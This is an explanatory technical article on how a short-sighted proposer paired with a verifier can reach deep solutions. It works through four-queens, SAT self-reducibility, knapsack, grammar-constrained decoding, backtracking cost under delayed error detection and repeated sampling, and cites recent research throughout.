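# Reaching deep solutions with a short-sighted proposer and a verifier

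## What are a proposer, a verifier and a deep problem?

Some problems, such as completing a crossword or writing a computer program that has a good set of tests, have solutions that take a long time to find but are quick to check. One way to solve them is to split the work in two. A *proposer* suggests the next step of a solution or a whole candidate solution, and a *verifier* accepts, rejects or scores each suggestion. A *search procedure* connects them by determining what the proposer works on next and what happens after a rejection.

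The arrangement dates back to at least the 1950s, when the mathematician D. H. Lehmer coined the word "backtrack" for one such procedure. Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?* that backtracking still underlies classical constraint solvers, planners and theorem provers. Classical solvers use a fixed rule as the proposer, such as "try the columns from left to right". Newer systems often use a large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, whose suggestions can be very good but aren't guaranteed to be correct.

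### Problems as trees

The four-queens problem is to place four queens on a 4×4 chessboard so that none attacks another. A queen attacks along its row, column and diagonals. No row can hold two queens, so a solver can place one queen in each row, starting from the top. At each step, it chooses one of four columns. The notation (2, 4) means a queen in column 2 of the first row and another in column 4 of the second.

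The positions form a tree. The empty board is the root, each position branches into four, and the bottom level holds 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256 complete candidates. The number of steps in a solution is the *depth* D, and the number of options at each step is the *branching factor* b. On this board both are 4. A deep problem is one with a large D. In general the bottom level holds b^D candidates, so the number of candidates grows exponentially with depth. Even with only two options per step, a tree 100 steps deep ends in about 10^30 candidates.

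Only two of the 256 candidates are solutions, (2, 4, 1, 3) and its mirror image (3, 1, 4, 2). An unfinished candidate is a *viable prefix* if it can be extended to a solution and a *dead end* if it cannot. The position (2) is a viable prefix, but the position (1), a single queen in the corner, is a dead end. Although no queens attack each other yet, every continuation runs out of safe squares by the fourth row.

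For a language model, someone has to choose what counts as a step. It might be a token (a word or fragment of a word), a line of algebra or a whole function in a program. *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says that finer steps allow more flexible guidance but increase branching and computation, while coarser steps shrink the tree but make the feedback less precise.

### What makes a proposer short-sighted

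A proposer is *short-sighted* when its suggestions look plausible locally but carry little information about whether they lead to a solution. Picture a player who puts each new queen on a random square that no earlier queen attacks. This player never makes a visible blunder, and still starts in a corner half the time. (After a good first move the rest of this small board is forced, so the player's whole difficulty sits in the step where the rules give no help at all.)

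Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) give a formal version in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*. They model step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy that takes the action with the highest local score in each state, where that score need not reflect later consequences. They prove that whenever such a score ranks one action above another, there is some environment in which the greedy choice gets no reward while the best path gets an arbitrarily large one. This worst-case result doesn't show how often real tasks look like that, but their experiments give some idea. A LLaMA 3.1 8B model answered questions by walking through a graph of facts, and at the first step greedy selection frequently took a "myopic trap", an action with a high immediate score and a poor eventual outcome. The strategies being compared performed equally well when the experimenters forced a correct first action, and all of them failed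 when the trap was forced. These traps closely resemble the corner queen, though the researchers built them on purpose.

There is also evidence from models' internal activations. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, trained small probes to predict a Qwen model's final answer from its activations while it was still reasoning. In the parity task, the model had to determine whether a given digit occurred an even or an odd number of times. The probe's accuracy was near chance until the model had counted the last digit, then passed 90%. Parity is a harsh test because a single digit flips the answer, and on easier tasks the probes did pick up a rough gist of the answer early. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) similarly reports that, in a Llama and a Qwen model, the link between present activations and future tokens weakened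 drastically the further ahead those tokens lay, but grew stronger as more output accumulated in the context.

Short-sightedness is a matter of degree, and recent reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do look ahead to some extent. Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026), in *SokoBench*, found that such models' planning degraded consistently once a simplified box-pushing puzzle needed more than 25 moves. Yet *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports valid plans of several hundred steps on standard planning tasks, all confirmed by an exact plan checker. The tasks differ, and newer models have since replaced those tested, so neither figure is a fixed limit. Whether a proposer is short-sighted also depends on the depth of the problem, so one that sees thirty steps ahead is still short-sighted on a problem three hundred steps deep.

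### How per-step errors compound

Suppose the proposer works without a verifier to reject its mistakes. Let p be the *per-step chance*, the probability that its next step keeps a viable prefix viable. The proposer reaches a solution only if all D steps succeed. If p is the same at every step and the steps are independent, this happens with probability p^D. At 99% per step, 10 steps all succeed about 90% of the time, 100 steps about 37% of the time, and 1,000 steps about once in 23,000 attempts.

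Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find how many steps a task can have if the proposer is to finish it with probability s. The answer is ln(s) / ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, that gives 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 steps at 99.9%. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore increases the reachable depth about tenfold. A 50% chance of finishing a 1,000-step problem requires an error rate below 0.07% per step.

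Both assumptions behind p^D are doubtful for real models. The first is that p stays constant. Sinha and colleagues gave models a table of words and numbers and had them keep a running sum, which required no planning. Qwen3-32B was nearly perfect on the first step, but its accuracy on the whole task fell below 50% within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual steps also fell as the sum went on, partly because the model's own earlier mistakes in its context made further mistakes more likely. Models that reasoned before answering did not show this effect, and GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps in one go.

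The other assumption is that the model never corrects itself. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) found that a constant failure rate for each minute a task would take a human fitted data from the research organisation METR reasonably well. At a constant rate, an agent with a 50% chance of completing a one-hour task has a 25% chance of completing a two-hour one. Ord took the fit as a sign that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes, but later concluded in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* that the rate probably isn't constant.

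Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that success rates at different task lengths cannot settle whether the failure rate changes during a task. If some tasks are harder than others but each has a constant failure rate, the pooled curve looks just as it would if the rate fell during every task. In Zhao's experiments, two reasoning models performed *the same first steps* less accurately when the task asked for twice as many steps overall, which is worse than independent compounding predicts. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) review a wider set of findings in *The Horizon Gap* and call independent compounding "a useful null model". That seems right, since a real proposer may do better or worse than the formula predicts. One way to do better is to notice a mistake and go back, but a model that does this is already doing the verifier's job.

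### Kinds of verifier

An *outcome verifier* judges only finished candidates, while a *process verifier* judges unfinished ones. Process verifiers differ in how much they can detect, and the lone corner queen is a good test case for telling them apart.

| Verifier | What it judges | Everyday example | Verdict on the corner queen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome verifier | Finished candidates only | A combination lock, which opens or stays shut | None until four queens stand |
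| Process verifier | Unfinished candidates | A cook tasting the soup halfway through | Depends on the type |
| Prefix oracle | Whether any completion exists, exactly | A lookout above a hedge maze who sees whether your path still reaches the exit | Reject |
| Conflict check | Violations already present | A calendar program that flags double bookings | Accept |
| Learned verifier | An estimate fitted to data | A spam filter | A score, perhaps 0.3 |

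Botta, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation*, define a *prefix oracle* that accepts a prefix if and only if it can be continued into a string that meets the constraint. The oracle is mostly a device for proofs, because anyone who could tell viable prefixes from dead ends with little computation would already have solved most of the problem.

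A *conflict check*, which detects only contradictions that already exist, is far easier to build. The calendar program flags two meetings at ten o'clock, but not that the remaining meetings no longer fit into the week. Phua and colleagues call the decision to backtrack "reactive" when a contradiction has already appeared and "proactive" when the verifier must detect a dead end before that happens. They call the proactive task strictly harder.

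A *learned verifier* is trained from data, so its judgments are estimates. It may judge finished or unfinished candidates. A *process reward model* (PRM) is a learned verifier that gives a numerical score to each step or prefix of a line of reasoning. In *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025) describe a popular recipe, which is to let the proposer finish many partial solutions, record how the finished ones score, and fit a model that predicts that score from the partial solution alone. Learned verifiers estimate different things. Some rate whether a step is sound in itself, some the chance that the solver will finish from that point, and some whether any completion exists. For example, a correct line of algebra in a hopeless approach should score high on soundness and low on the chance of finishing.

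Verifiers also differ in how late they catch a mistake. The *exposure delay* L is the number of steps taken, counting the wrong one, before the verifier can detect the mistake. If L = 1, the verifier can detect it immediately. For an outcome verifier, L equals the full depth D when the first step is wrong.

A verifier can accept something wrong or reject something right. The *false acceptance rate* a and the *false rejection rate* r measure how often it makes each error. A spam filter makes the first error when it lets junk into the inbox, and the second when it puts a real letter in the spam folder. Whether a verdict is an error depends on the question the verifier is used to answer. The conflict check is right to pass the corner queen if the question is whether any queen attacks another, but this is a false acceptance if the question is whether the board can still be completed. The check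 never makes a false rejection on this board, because adding more queens doesn't remove an existing attack.

Some designs let the verifier answer "unknown". In *CORE* (2026), a search method for language models, the verifier may do this when it can show neither that the step is valid nor that there is a genuine conflict. The search can then keep the step provisionally, and a separate final check judges the complete candidate.

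### Search procedures in outline

The simplest procedure is *resampling until acceptance*, also known as rejection sampling. The proposer writes a complete candidate and the verifier checks it. If the verifier rejects it, the proposer starts again from scratch. The expected number of attempts is one divided by the chance of success. A proposer that picks columns at random on the four-queens board therefore needs 128 attempts on average, and the 99% proposer on a 1,000-step problem needs about 23,000.

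*Best-of-N* fixes the number of attempts in advance. The proposer writes N complete candidates and the procedure keeps the one the verifier scores highest. It suits verifiers that give scores instead of verdicts. It returns a candidate even when all N are wrong.

In *step-by-step rejection*, the verifier checks each step as it is proposed, and the proposer retries only that step until one passes. This keeps the steps already accepted, which under favourable conditions reduces the work by a factor exponential in the depth. The procedure never gets stuck with a prefix oracle, but it can with a conflict check. For example, the corner queen passes the check, but a row or two later no column does.

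*Backtracking* deals with this by erasing steps that the verifier has already accepted. The classical version returns to the most recent step with an untried option. If the tree is finite and contains a solution, this version eventually finds one, provided the verifier never rejects a viable prefix. Botta and colleagues use a looser version for language models. After a rejection, it erases a fixed number of tokens and regenerates them, up to a set quota of erasures.

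*Beam search* extends several prefixes at once, ranks the results and keeps the best few, say eight. It considers more prefixes but looks no further ahead. Wang and colleagues prove that for every beam width, there is an environment where ranking by accumulated local scores discards the only good prefix at the first step.

*Monte Carlo tree search*, which came from game-playing programs, judges early steps by trying out continuations. Each round picks a prefix that has done well or has had few visits, extends it, and either plays the extension out to the end or uses a learned model to estimate the result. The search then updates the record of every prefix along the path, so an early step's score reflects what it led to. The proposer can stay short-sighted because the playouts show where its steps lead, but the playouts are only as informative as the verdicts at the end of them.

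## How does rejecting wrong steps let a short-sighted proposer reach a deep solution?

A proposer that works alone has to get all D steps right, and its chance of doing so shrinks as p^D, where p is its chance of getting a single step right. If a verifier rejects each wrong step as it is proposed, the proposer only has to retry that step. With a prefix oracle as the verifier, the expected number of proposals grows in proportion to the depth, even if the proposer is guessing, as long as every step has some chance of being right.

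### The cost with and without a prefix oracle

Suppose the search has reached a viable prefix. The proposer suggests a next step, and with probability at least p the longer prefix is still viable. The oracle accepts the step in that case and rejects it otherwise. After a rejection, the proposer makes a fresh attempt from the same prefix. Let E be the expected number of proposals for this step. The search always makes one proposal, and with probability at most 1 − p it has to repeat the step. So E ≤ 1 + (1 − p)E, which gives E ≤ 1/p.

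The oracle accepts only viable prefixes, so the next step also starts from a viable prefix and the same argument applies. Adding up the D steps gives at most D/p proposals. The steps don't have to be independent, and the chance of success may vary from step to step, provided it never falls below p.

If the proposer writes whole candidates and the verifier checks only the end, each candidate takes D proposals. When the chance of a correct proposal is exactly p at every step, a fraction p^D of the candidates are solutions, so the expected number of proposals needed to find one is D/p^D.

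For D = 30 and p = 1/2, the first method needs 60 proposals on average and the second about 32 billion. At a thousand proposals per second, the first takes less than a tenth of a second and the second roughly a year. Fewer than one in a thousand runs of the first method need more than 90 proposals.

| Depth D | Per-step chance p | Proposals with a prefix oracle, D/p | Proposals when checking only the end, D/p^D |
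|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.99 | 10.1 | 11.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1,010 | 23 million |
| 30 | 0.5 | 60 | 32 billion |
| 60 | 0.5 | 120 | 7 × 10^19 |
| 30 | 0.01 | 3,000 | 3 × 10^61 |

The oracle helps most when the proposer is bad and the problem is deep, and adds almost nothing when a good proposer works on a short problem. Even if each proposal has a 1 in 100 chance of being right, a 30-step solution takes only about 3,000 proposals.

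The four-queens board shows the same effect on a small scale. A proposer that picks columns at random has a 1/2 chance of a viable pick in the first row, where two of the four columns are viable, and a 1/4 chance in each later row, where only one is. With a prefix oracle, it needs 2 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 14 proposals on average. Without one, it needs 128 complete boards on average, or 512 proposals.

The two verifiers differ in how many candidates a single rejection rules out. The 30-step problem with two options per step has about a billion complete candidates. An outcome verifier rules out only one of them with each rejection, while a prefix oracle that rejects a first step rules out half a billion. Similarly, a combination lock with 30 dials is hard to open by trial and error if you get no feedback until every dial is right, but easy if each dial clicks when it is set correctly.

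The proposer can also make several proposals for each step at once. Sunkaraneni, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models*, prove that the overall chance of failure is at most the number of steps times the largest chance of failure at any one step. In the 30-step example, 12 simultaneous proposals for a step all fail with probability 1/4,096. Making 12 proposals at every step takes 360 in total and fails less than 1% of the time.

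Their proof also requires each accepted step to make progress, which they measure with a number that must fall at every step and reaches zero at a solution. On a chessboard this comes for free, because each queen fills a row. In algebra it doesn't. A solver could add 3 to both sides of an equation and then subtract it again forever, and a prefix oracle would accept every line. (Their experiments mostly concern choosing among finished answers, so they don't test the multi-step result much.)

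### Proofs about language models

Botta and colleagues prove the simplest form of the contrast for language models. Their *tokenwise rejection sampling* rejects step by step, where each step is a single token and the verifier is a prefix oracle.

Their example has a two-letter alphabet, 0 and 1, and a proposer that picks each letter with equal probability. The only correct string of length D is all zeros. Sampling whole strings takes D × 2^D calls to the proposer on average, while tokenwise rejection sampling takes 2D. These are the two formulas above with p = 1/2. The answer is deliberately obvious to a person, but the algorithm has access only to the proposer and the verifier. The example shows that the verifier's feedback alone can account for an exponential saving.

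A second construction in the same work shows why p has to stay above zero. The task is to produce a D-bit string that has an even number of ones and that the proposer can generate. The proposer flips fair coins for the first D − 1 bits, then always picks the last bit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret sequence. Any algorithm needs on the order of 2^(D−1) calls to find that sequence. Botta and colleagues use this to show that generation can be intractable without a process verifier. A prefix oracle as they define it wouldn't help here. Every sequence of D − 1 bits has an even completion, so the oracle accepts them all, and the search then gets stuck because the proposer never suggests the last bit it needs. The D/p bound therefore needs a stricter meaning of "viable", in which the proposer has some chance of completing the prefix.

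Tokenwise rejection sampling also changes how often each solution comes up. For example, if every three-bit string except 111 is allowed, a fair sampler would return each of the seven allowed strings equally often. Step-by-step rejection returns 110 a quarter of the time and each of the others an eighth of the time, because every attempt that begins with 11 has to end up as 110. This matters to someone who wants a varied set of test cases, but not to someone who wants one working proof.

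Rohatgi and colleagues study the harder task of returning correct answers in the right proportions. Their ideal verifier is an exact *value function*, which gives the probability that the proposer will reach a correct answer if it continues alone from a given prefix. In the three-bit example, the value is 1 after 10 and 1/2 after 11. A search that accepts steps in proportion to these values accepts 11 half as often as 10, so it no longer returns 110 too often.

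They use two *coverage coefficients* to measure how much computation is needed. Let π_ref be the proposer's distribution over answers, and let π* be that distribution with all wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled.

- The *sequence-level coefficient* C_seq is the largest ratio π*(y) / π_ref(y) over complete answers y.
- The *action-level coefficient* C_act is the largest such ratio for a single step, given the steps before it.

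When answers are either right or wrong, C_seq equals one divided by the proposer's chance of getting a whole answer right. In the all-zeros example, C_seq is 2^D and C_act is 2. For a correct answer, the sequence-level ratio is the product of the step-level ratios, so D factors of two multiply to 2^D. The number of attempts needed when sampling whole answers scales with C_seq, while step-by-step sampling with the exact value function takes about D × C_act steps, up to logarithmic factors.

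If a problem has a single solution and the proposer has the same chance p of getting each step right, the two coefficients are 1/p^D and 1/p. With several solutions, they can differ from these formulas. A viable step may lead to a region where the proposer almost never succeeds, and a sampler that must draw solutions in the right proportions has to avoid such steps most of the time. The coefficients describe the general case, but D/p is enough for finding one solution with a yes-or-no oracle.

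Rohatgi and colleagues prove that, in general, even a cleverer algorithm can't avoid an exponential number of checks using an outcome verifier alone. They hide a small random set of rewarded strings among all strings of length D, so that C_seq is at most some number C. An algorithm that checks fewer than C/40 complete strings has at most a one-in-four chance of finding any reward, averaged over the possible choices of that set. If it finds none, it can't distinguish this problem from one with no rewarded strings. The number of checks must therefore grow in proportion to C. The proof assumes that the algorithm can only sample and check, but real problems often have structure that a solver can exploit.

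### Finding a solution by asking whether one exists

Complexity theorists have called the same idea *self-reducibility* since at least the 1970s. Their standard example is satisfiability (SAT), where the problem is a logical formula whose variables can each be true (1) or false (0), and a solution is an assignment of values that makes the formula true. *Notes on Complexity Theory* (Katz, 2011) shows how to find a solution using a procedure that determines only whether a formula has one.

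Take this formula with three variables:

(x1 or x2) and (not x2 or x3) and (not x3 or x1)

1. Ask whether the formula has a solution. It does.
2. Set x1 = 0 and ask whether the remaining formula has a solution. It doesn't. The first bracket would force x2 = 1, the second would then force x3 = 1, and the third would fail. So x1 must be 1.
3. Keep x1 = 1, set x2 = 0 and ask again. The answer is yes, so keep it.
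4. Set x3 = 0 and ask again. The answer is yes, and (1, 0, 0) is a solution.

With n variables this takes n + 1 questions, although there are 2^n possible assignments. The proposer follows a fixed rule, "try 0 first". Hadzilacos (2025), in *Decision, search, and optimization problems; self reducibility*, explains that the method works because the remaining formula still has a solution after every step. This invariant means that the current prefix is always viable. The second step resembles the corner queen because setting x1 = 0 breaks none of the three brackets by itself.

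The method can find the best solution, not just any solution. To find the cheapest round trip through a set of cities, Hadzilacos suggests first finding the lowest possible cost by repeatedly asking "is there a tour that costs at most b?" and halving the range of possible costs each time. Trying the costs one by one could take exponentially many questions, because a 50-digit cost can be nearly 10^50.

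This is easy for SAT because fixing a variable leaves a smaller SAT problem, so a procedure that decides whole formulas also works as a prefix oracle. Katz extends the result to all *NP-complete* problems. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every yes has a certificate that a computer can check quickly, in time that grows as a power of the problem's size. The NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in that a fast method for one would give a fast method for all of NP. Katz's proof replaces "does a certificate exist?" with "does a certificate exist that begins with these bits?". The second question is also in NP, and because the original problem is NP-complete, a fast translation turns it into a question of the first kind.

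Factoring a whole number shows why the second question matters. A fast algorithm can decide whether a number has any factors besides 1 and itself, but nobody knows a fast way to find them, and much of cryptography depends on this. Knowing only that a solution exists does not guide the search. An oracle for "is there a factor that begins with these bits?" would be enough to find a 1,024-bit factor in roughly a thousand questions.

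### Where the foresight went

In the 30-step example, the proposer chooses each step by coin flip, so it has no information about which steps lead to a solution. The search still finds one in about 60 proposals. The information must come from the oracle, because it accepts each step only if the path so far can still be extended to a full 30-step solution.

With a perfect process verifier, the search could work without a proposer. As Botta and colleagues remark, it can try every option at every position, which takes at most b × D verifier calls. For a language model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and an answer 1,000 tokens long, that is 50 million calls. A proposer with p = 0.9 reduces this to about 1,100. So the perfect verifier lets the search reach a deep solution, and the proposer reduces the number of bad options tried at each step.

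The oracle is called only a few times, but each call may require a large search. On the four-queens board, an oracle built in the obvious way does the backtracking itself, checking (1, 3), (1, 4) and (1, 4, 2) before it can reject the corner queen. Botta and colleagues count only calls to the proposer, which leaves this work out. That is reasonable when running the language model takes most of the compute, but 2D is then only a count of proposals and doesn't include the verifier's running time.

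The *knapsack problem*, which is to choose some of D given numbers so that they add up to exactly c, shows how much work a prefix oracle can hide. Suppose the numbers are 4, 7, 11, 18 and 26 and the target is 30. Checking a finished choice only requires adding up the chosen numbers, and 4 + 26 is the only choice that works. The proposer goes through the numbers in order and flips a coin to take or leave each one. If it takes 4 and then 7, the total is 11, far below the target, so nothing looks wrong. A conflict check that flags totals above 30 would pass this, and would still pass 4 + 7 + 18 = 29. A prefix oracle would reject the 7, because no selection from 11, 18 and 26 adds up to the missing 19.

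To reject a wrong step, the oracle has to solve another knapsack problem with the numbers that are left. Knapsack is *NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. A fast prefix oracle and a coin-flipping proposer would together solve it in about 2D proposals, since at least one of the two options is always viable at a viable prefix. So no fast prefix oracle for knapsack exists unless every problem in NP has a fast solution, which most researchers doubt. Botta and colleagues prove that generating a correct answer can be NP-hard even when checking one is quick. Rohatgi and colleagues similarly observe that exact value functions are typically intractable to compute.

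I think this makes the D/p result circular in the worst case, such as the hardest instances of knapsack or SAT, because the search is easy only once somebody has already solved the problem. But most problems people care about aren't worst cases.

Knapsack is easy when the numbers are small. A program can work backwards through the list and record in a table which totals the remaining numbers can reach. The oracle can then answer each question with a single look-up. The table has about D × c entries, so it is tiny for a target of 30 but too large to store for a target with a hundred digits.

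### Problems with an affordable prefix oracle

The look-ahead can also be done in advance for grammars. Programs often need a language model's output in a strict format such as JSON, a notation for structured data in which one missing quotation mark can make the whole output unusable. *Grammar-constrained decoding* sets a token's probability to zero if no continuation after it could make the output grammatical. *Machine-Checked Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (Bhat, Dandu and colleagues, 2026) studies one such checker, GreatGramma, and proves in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, that from any viable prefix it allows exactly the tokens that keep the prefix viable. GreatGramma is therefore a prefix oracle, and it is fast enough to run at every token.

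Checking is fast because the checker needs only a short summary of the text so far. In a grammar for sums such as (1+2)+3, the summary records which symbol is unfinished and which brackets are open. The checker allows a closing bracket after "(1" but not after "1", where no bracket is open. Before generation starts, GreatGramma works out which grammatical symbols each token could produce from each state. During generation, it only has to compare those symbols with the open brackets.

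Even in this favourable case, Bhat and colleagues found a bug in the published method while writing their proof. The bug could let the model stop in the middle of an unfinished symbol. Their proof also relies on an assumption about spaces and line breaks that languages such as Python may not satisfy. A grammatical output can still be wrong. The checker guarantees that a weather request has a field for the city, but the model may fill in the wrong city.

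Constraints on what a program means are harder to check. *Type checking* rejects programs that mix incompatible kinds of data, such as text where a number belongs. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) describes a checker in which every reachable state has a path to an accepting state, so every prefix it accepts has a well-typed completion. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) illustrates how checking an unfinished program differs from checking a finished one. `1 + myString` looks like a type error, but the model may be about to write `1 + myString.length`, which is fine. An existing attack on the chessboard never goes away, but the next few characters of a program can remove an apparent violation, and a conflict check that ignores this will reject viable prefixes.

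ChopChop handles the problem by analyzing all the programs that could begin with the current text. Suppose the task is to write a sum of odd numbers whose total is even, and the model has written "1+2". Adding a plus sign now would rule out every valid answer, because the even number 2 would become a complete term. Another digit is still allowed, since the text might become "1+221". ChopChop represents the infinite set of possible completions as a finite structure with loops, removes the completions that break the constraint, and checks whether any remain.

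Nagy and colleagues note that this last question is undecidable in general, even for constraints that a computer can check on any finished program. No algorithm can answer it correctly in every case. ChopChop therefore lets users supply rules that may only approximate the set of valid completions. If a rule keeps too many completions, the verifier will accept some dead ends, and the mistake will show up only after more steps.

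## What happens when a mistake shows up late or only at the end?

Most real verifiers detect a mistake only once it has led to a visible violation, whereas a prefix oracle can detect a dead end in advance. Until the violation appears, the search keeps building on the mistake. Backtracking can still recover, but it first has to rule out everything that might have followed from the mistake. The work this takes depends on how long the mistake stays hidden and how many plausible continuations it has.

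### A corner queen, step by step

On the same four-queens board, the verifier is a conflict check. The solver tries the columns from left to right and backtracks when a row has no safe column left.

1. The solver puts a queen in column 1 of the first row. The board is otherwise empty, so the check passes it.
2. In the second row, the corner queen attacks columns 1 and 2. Column 3 is safe, giving (1, 3).
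3. In the third row, the two queens attack all four columns. The solver removes the second queen.
4. It tries column 4 in the second row, which is safe, and then column 2 in the third row, which is also safe. The position is now (1, 4, 2).
5. In the fourth row, every column is under attack. The third and second rows have no other safe column either, so the solver finally removes the corner queen.
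6. It puts the first queen in column 2 and reaches the solution (2, 4, 1, 3) without removing another queen.

If each square tried counts as one check, the solver makes 26 checks, 17 of them on the corner queen and its continuations. With a prefix oracle, it would reject the corner on the first check and finish after 10 in total. The exposure delay depends on the branch. After (1, 3) the violation appears in the third row, so L = 3, and after (1, 4, 2) it appears in the fourth, so L = 4.

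The conflict check supports only what Phua and colleagues call reactive backtracking. They measured the value of the proactive kind on satisfiability problems with 50 variables. A small neural network chose which variable to set and to what value, and the experimenters changed only what triggered a retreat. With reactive checks alone, the search solved 51% of the problems within its budget and backtracked 518 times per solved problem. When an exact solver also flagged dead ends in advance, the search solved every problem and backtracked about twice per problem. (An exact solver can finish problems of this size by itself, so the experiment shows what foresight is worth and isn't a practical method.)

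### What each step of delay costs

Suppose every viable prefix has b options, exactly one of which is viable. Suppose also that the verifier rejects a wrong path exactly L steps in, counting the wrong step, and accepts everything before that. To rule out one wrong option, the solver has to check the option itself, its b continuations, their b² continuations and so on through L levels. That makes

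1 + b + b² + … + b^(L−1)

checks. In the worst case the solver tries all b − 1 wrong options first. Multiplying the sum by b − 1 gives b^L − 1, and the check of the right option brings the total to b^L. For example, with b = 3 and L = 2, each of the two wrong options takes 1 + 3 = 4 checks, and the right one makes 9.

The solver does this at most once for each of the D steps, so backtracking makes at most D × b^L checks. The table shows the bound for three options per step.

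| Exposure delay L | Checks at depth 30 | Checks at depth 60 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 180 |
| 3 | 810 | 1,620 |
| 5 | 7,290 | 14,580 |
| 10 | 1.8 million | 3.5 million |
| 15 | 430 million | 861 million |

Doubling the depth doubles the amount of search, while doubling the delay from 5 to 10 multiplies it by 243. Delay therefore matters far more than depth in this model, as long as it stays the same when the problem gets deeper. But delay often grows with depth. A bad assumption can go unnoticed for more steps in a longer proof, and with an outcome verifier the delay for a wrong first step is the whole depth.

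The bound is a worst case and can be very loose. If the right option is equally likely to come anywhere in the order, the average is about half the bound. The bound can also be loose because a problem may have several solutions, and because a wrong step near the end can't be followed by L more steps before the candidate ends.

A larger gap comes from the assumption that every continuation of a mistake looks fine until step L. On the chessboard, most continuations of a bad position break a rule immediately. The formula allows 85 checks for the corner queen and its continuations when L = 4, but the solver needed only 17. Suppose that in the 30-step problem with L = 10, only one of the three continuations passes the check at each step along a wrong path. Ruling out a wrong option then takes 28 checks instead of 29,524, and the whole search takes at most 1,710 checks instead of 1.8 million. A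 long delay is therefore manageable only if wrong paths have few plausible continuations.

A better proposer helps less than one might hope. If it puts the right option first 90% of the time and second otherwise, then with D = 30, b = 3 and L = 10 the search still needs about 89,000 checks on average, because the proposer makes about three mistakes and each adds nearly 30,000 checks.

Phua and colleagues prove a bound that doesn't require equal branching. If the verifier never rejects a viable prefix, the number of extra backtracks compared with a perfect verifier is at most the total size of the dead subtrees it lets the search enter. Late detection then only makes the search take longer.

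### When a language model looks for its own mistakes

A reasoning model can do something like backtracking in its own text. It writes an attempt, picks a step to treat as the mistake, and tries again with the failed attempt still in its context. Wolf, Wies and Shashua (2026) analyze this process mathematically in *When Does In-Context Search Help?* In their analysis, each time the reasoning model treats a step as the mistake, that step becomes less likely in later attempts.

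If the model can often find the earliest wrong step, the number of attempts grows only polynomially with the length of the solution, even when the chance of a correct single attempt shrinks exponentially. If it may instead blame a step up to Δ steps later, their bound grows as

n × W × (1 + W + … + W^Δ),

where n is the solution length and W the number of options per step. Since Δ is L − 1, this grows with delay in the same way as D × b^L. It counts whole attempts where D × b^L counts single checks, and it has further factors for how reliable the feedback is. The proof also assumes that the blame moves upwards. Once the model has blamed every continuation of a wrong step, it blames the step itself, much as the chess solver removes the corner queen after running out of columns.

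Very late feedback can provably delay any improvement on the first step. Suppose the model attributes failures only to steps in the second half of the solution until it has eliminated all the wrong ones there, and every wrong prefix in the first half has at least two continuations. Then for the first 2^(n/2) attempts, the model is no more likely to choose the right first step than it was at the start. For a 40-step solution, that is about a million attempts.

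Wolf and colleagues inserted one wrong calculation into chains of arithmetic and asked a small Qwen model to find the earliest error. A fair share of its answers named the wrong step itself, and a few named later steps. The result is encouraging, but the task is fairly easy because a wrong sum is visible on its own line, while a queen in the corner breaks no rule when the solver places it.

The D × b^L bound assumes that the search never returns to a branch it has ruled out. A conventional program guarantees this by keeping a record, but a second experiment found that three small DeepSeek reasoning models often did return to such branches in their failed attempts at problems from AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. When the models always chose their most likely next token, between 44% and 83% of the failed attempts went back to a prefix the model had already found to be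 wrong. Random sampling reduced this to between 28% and 48%, and larger models did it less often.

### Checking only the finished answer

With an outcome verifier, the formula D × b^L overestimates the number of checks, because it gives more checks than the tree has positions. Even so, a tree of depth 30 with three options per step has about 3 × 10^14 positions, which is far too many to search.

The parity problem of Botta and colleagues shows why a cleverer search may not help. The proposer can produce a string with an even number of ones only after one secret sequence of D − 1 bits. When the algorithm queries the proposer with a shorter sequence, the next bit is a fair coin flip whatever the secret is, so the answer gives no information about the secret. A query with a full sequence of D − 1 bits either finds the secret or rules out one possibility. The algorithm can't just write all zeros,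 although that string has an even number of ones, because the task requires a string that the proposer could have produced.

For D = 30, the lower bound of 2^(D−1) calls is about 537 million. This applies when the secret comes last in the algorithm's order. A secret chosen at random takes about half as many calls on average, which is still exponential. Botta and colleagues think a similar obstacle is plausible in practice, because language models often behave unpredictably on long and unusual strings. But the construction deliberately removes every clue, while a real program that fails its tests usually fails some of them in an informative way.

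The usual response to late feedback is *repeated sampling*, in which the proposer makes many independent attempts and the verifier checks each finished one. *Coverage*, also called pass@k, is the share of problems solved at least once in k attempts. If the proposer solves a problem with probability q per attempt, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) averages this chance over all problems.

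*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports the best-known early measurements. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real software bugs and feature requests, a DeepSeek coding model solved 15.9% in one attempt. With 250 attempts at each problem, it solved 56% at least once, compared with 43% for the best single-attempt system of the time. Each attempt averaged 9.9 steps of searching the code, planning and editing, according to *More Bang for the Buck* (2026). The software's own tests then checked the result.

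If every problem had a 15.9% chance of being solved per attempt, 250 attempts would have solved practically all of them. They solved only 56%, so the problems differ enormously in difficulty, and q must be close to zero for many of them. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) credits Schaeffer and colleagues with this explanation of why coverage tends to follow a power law. The easy problems are solved early, and each doubling of attempts solves a few more of the hard ones.

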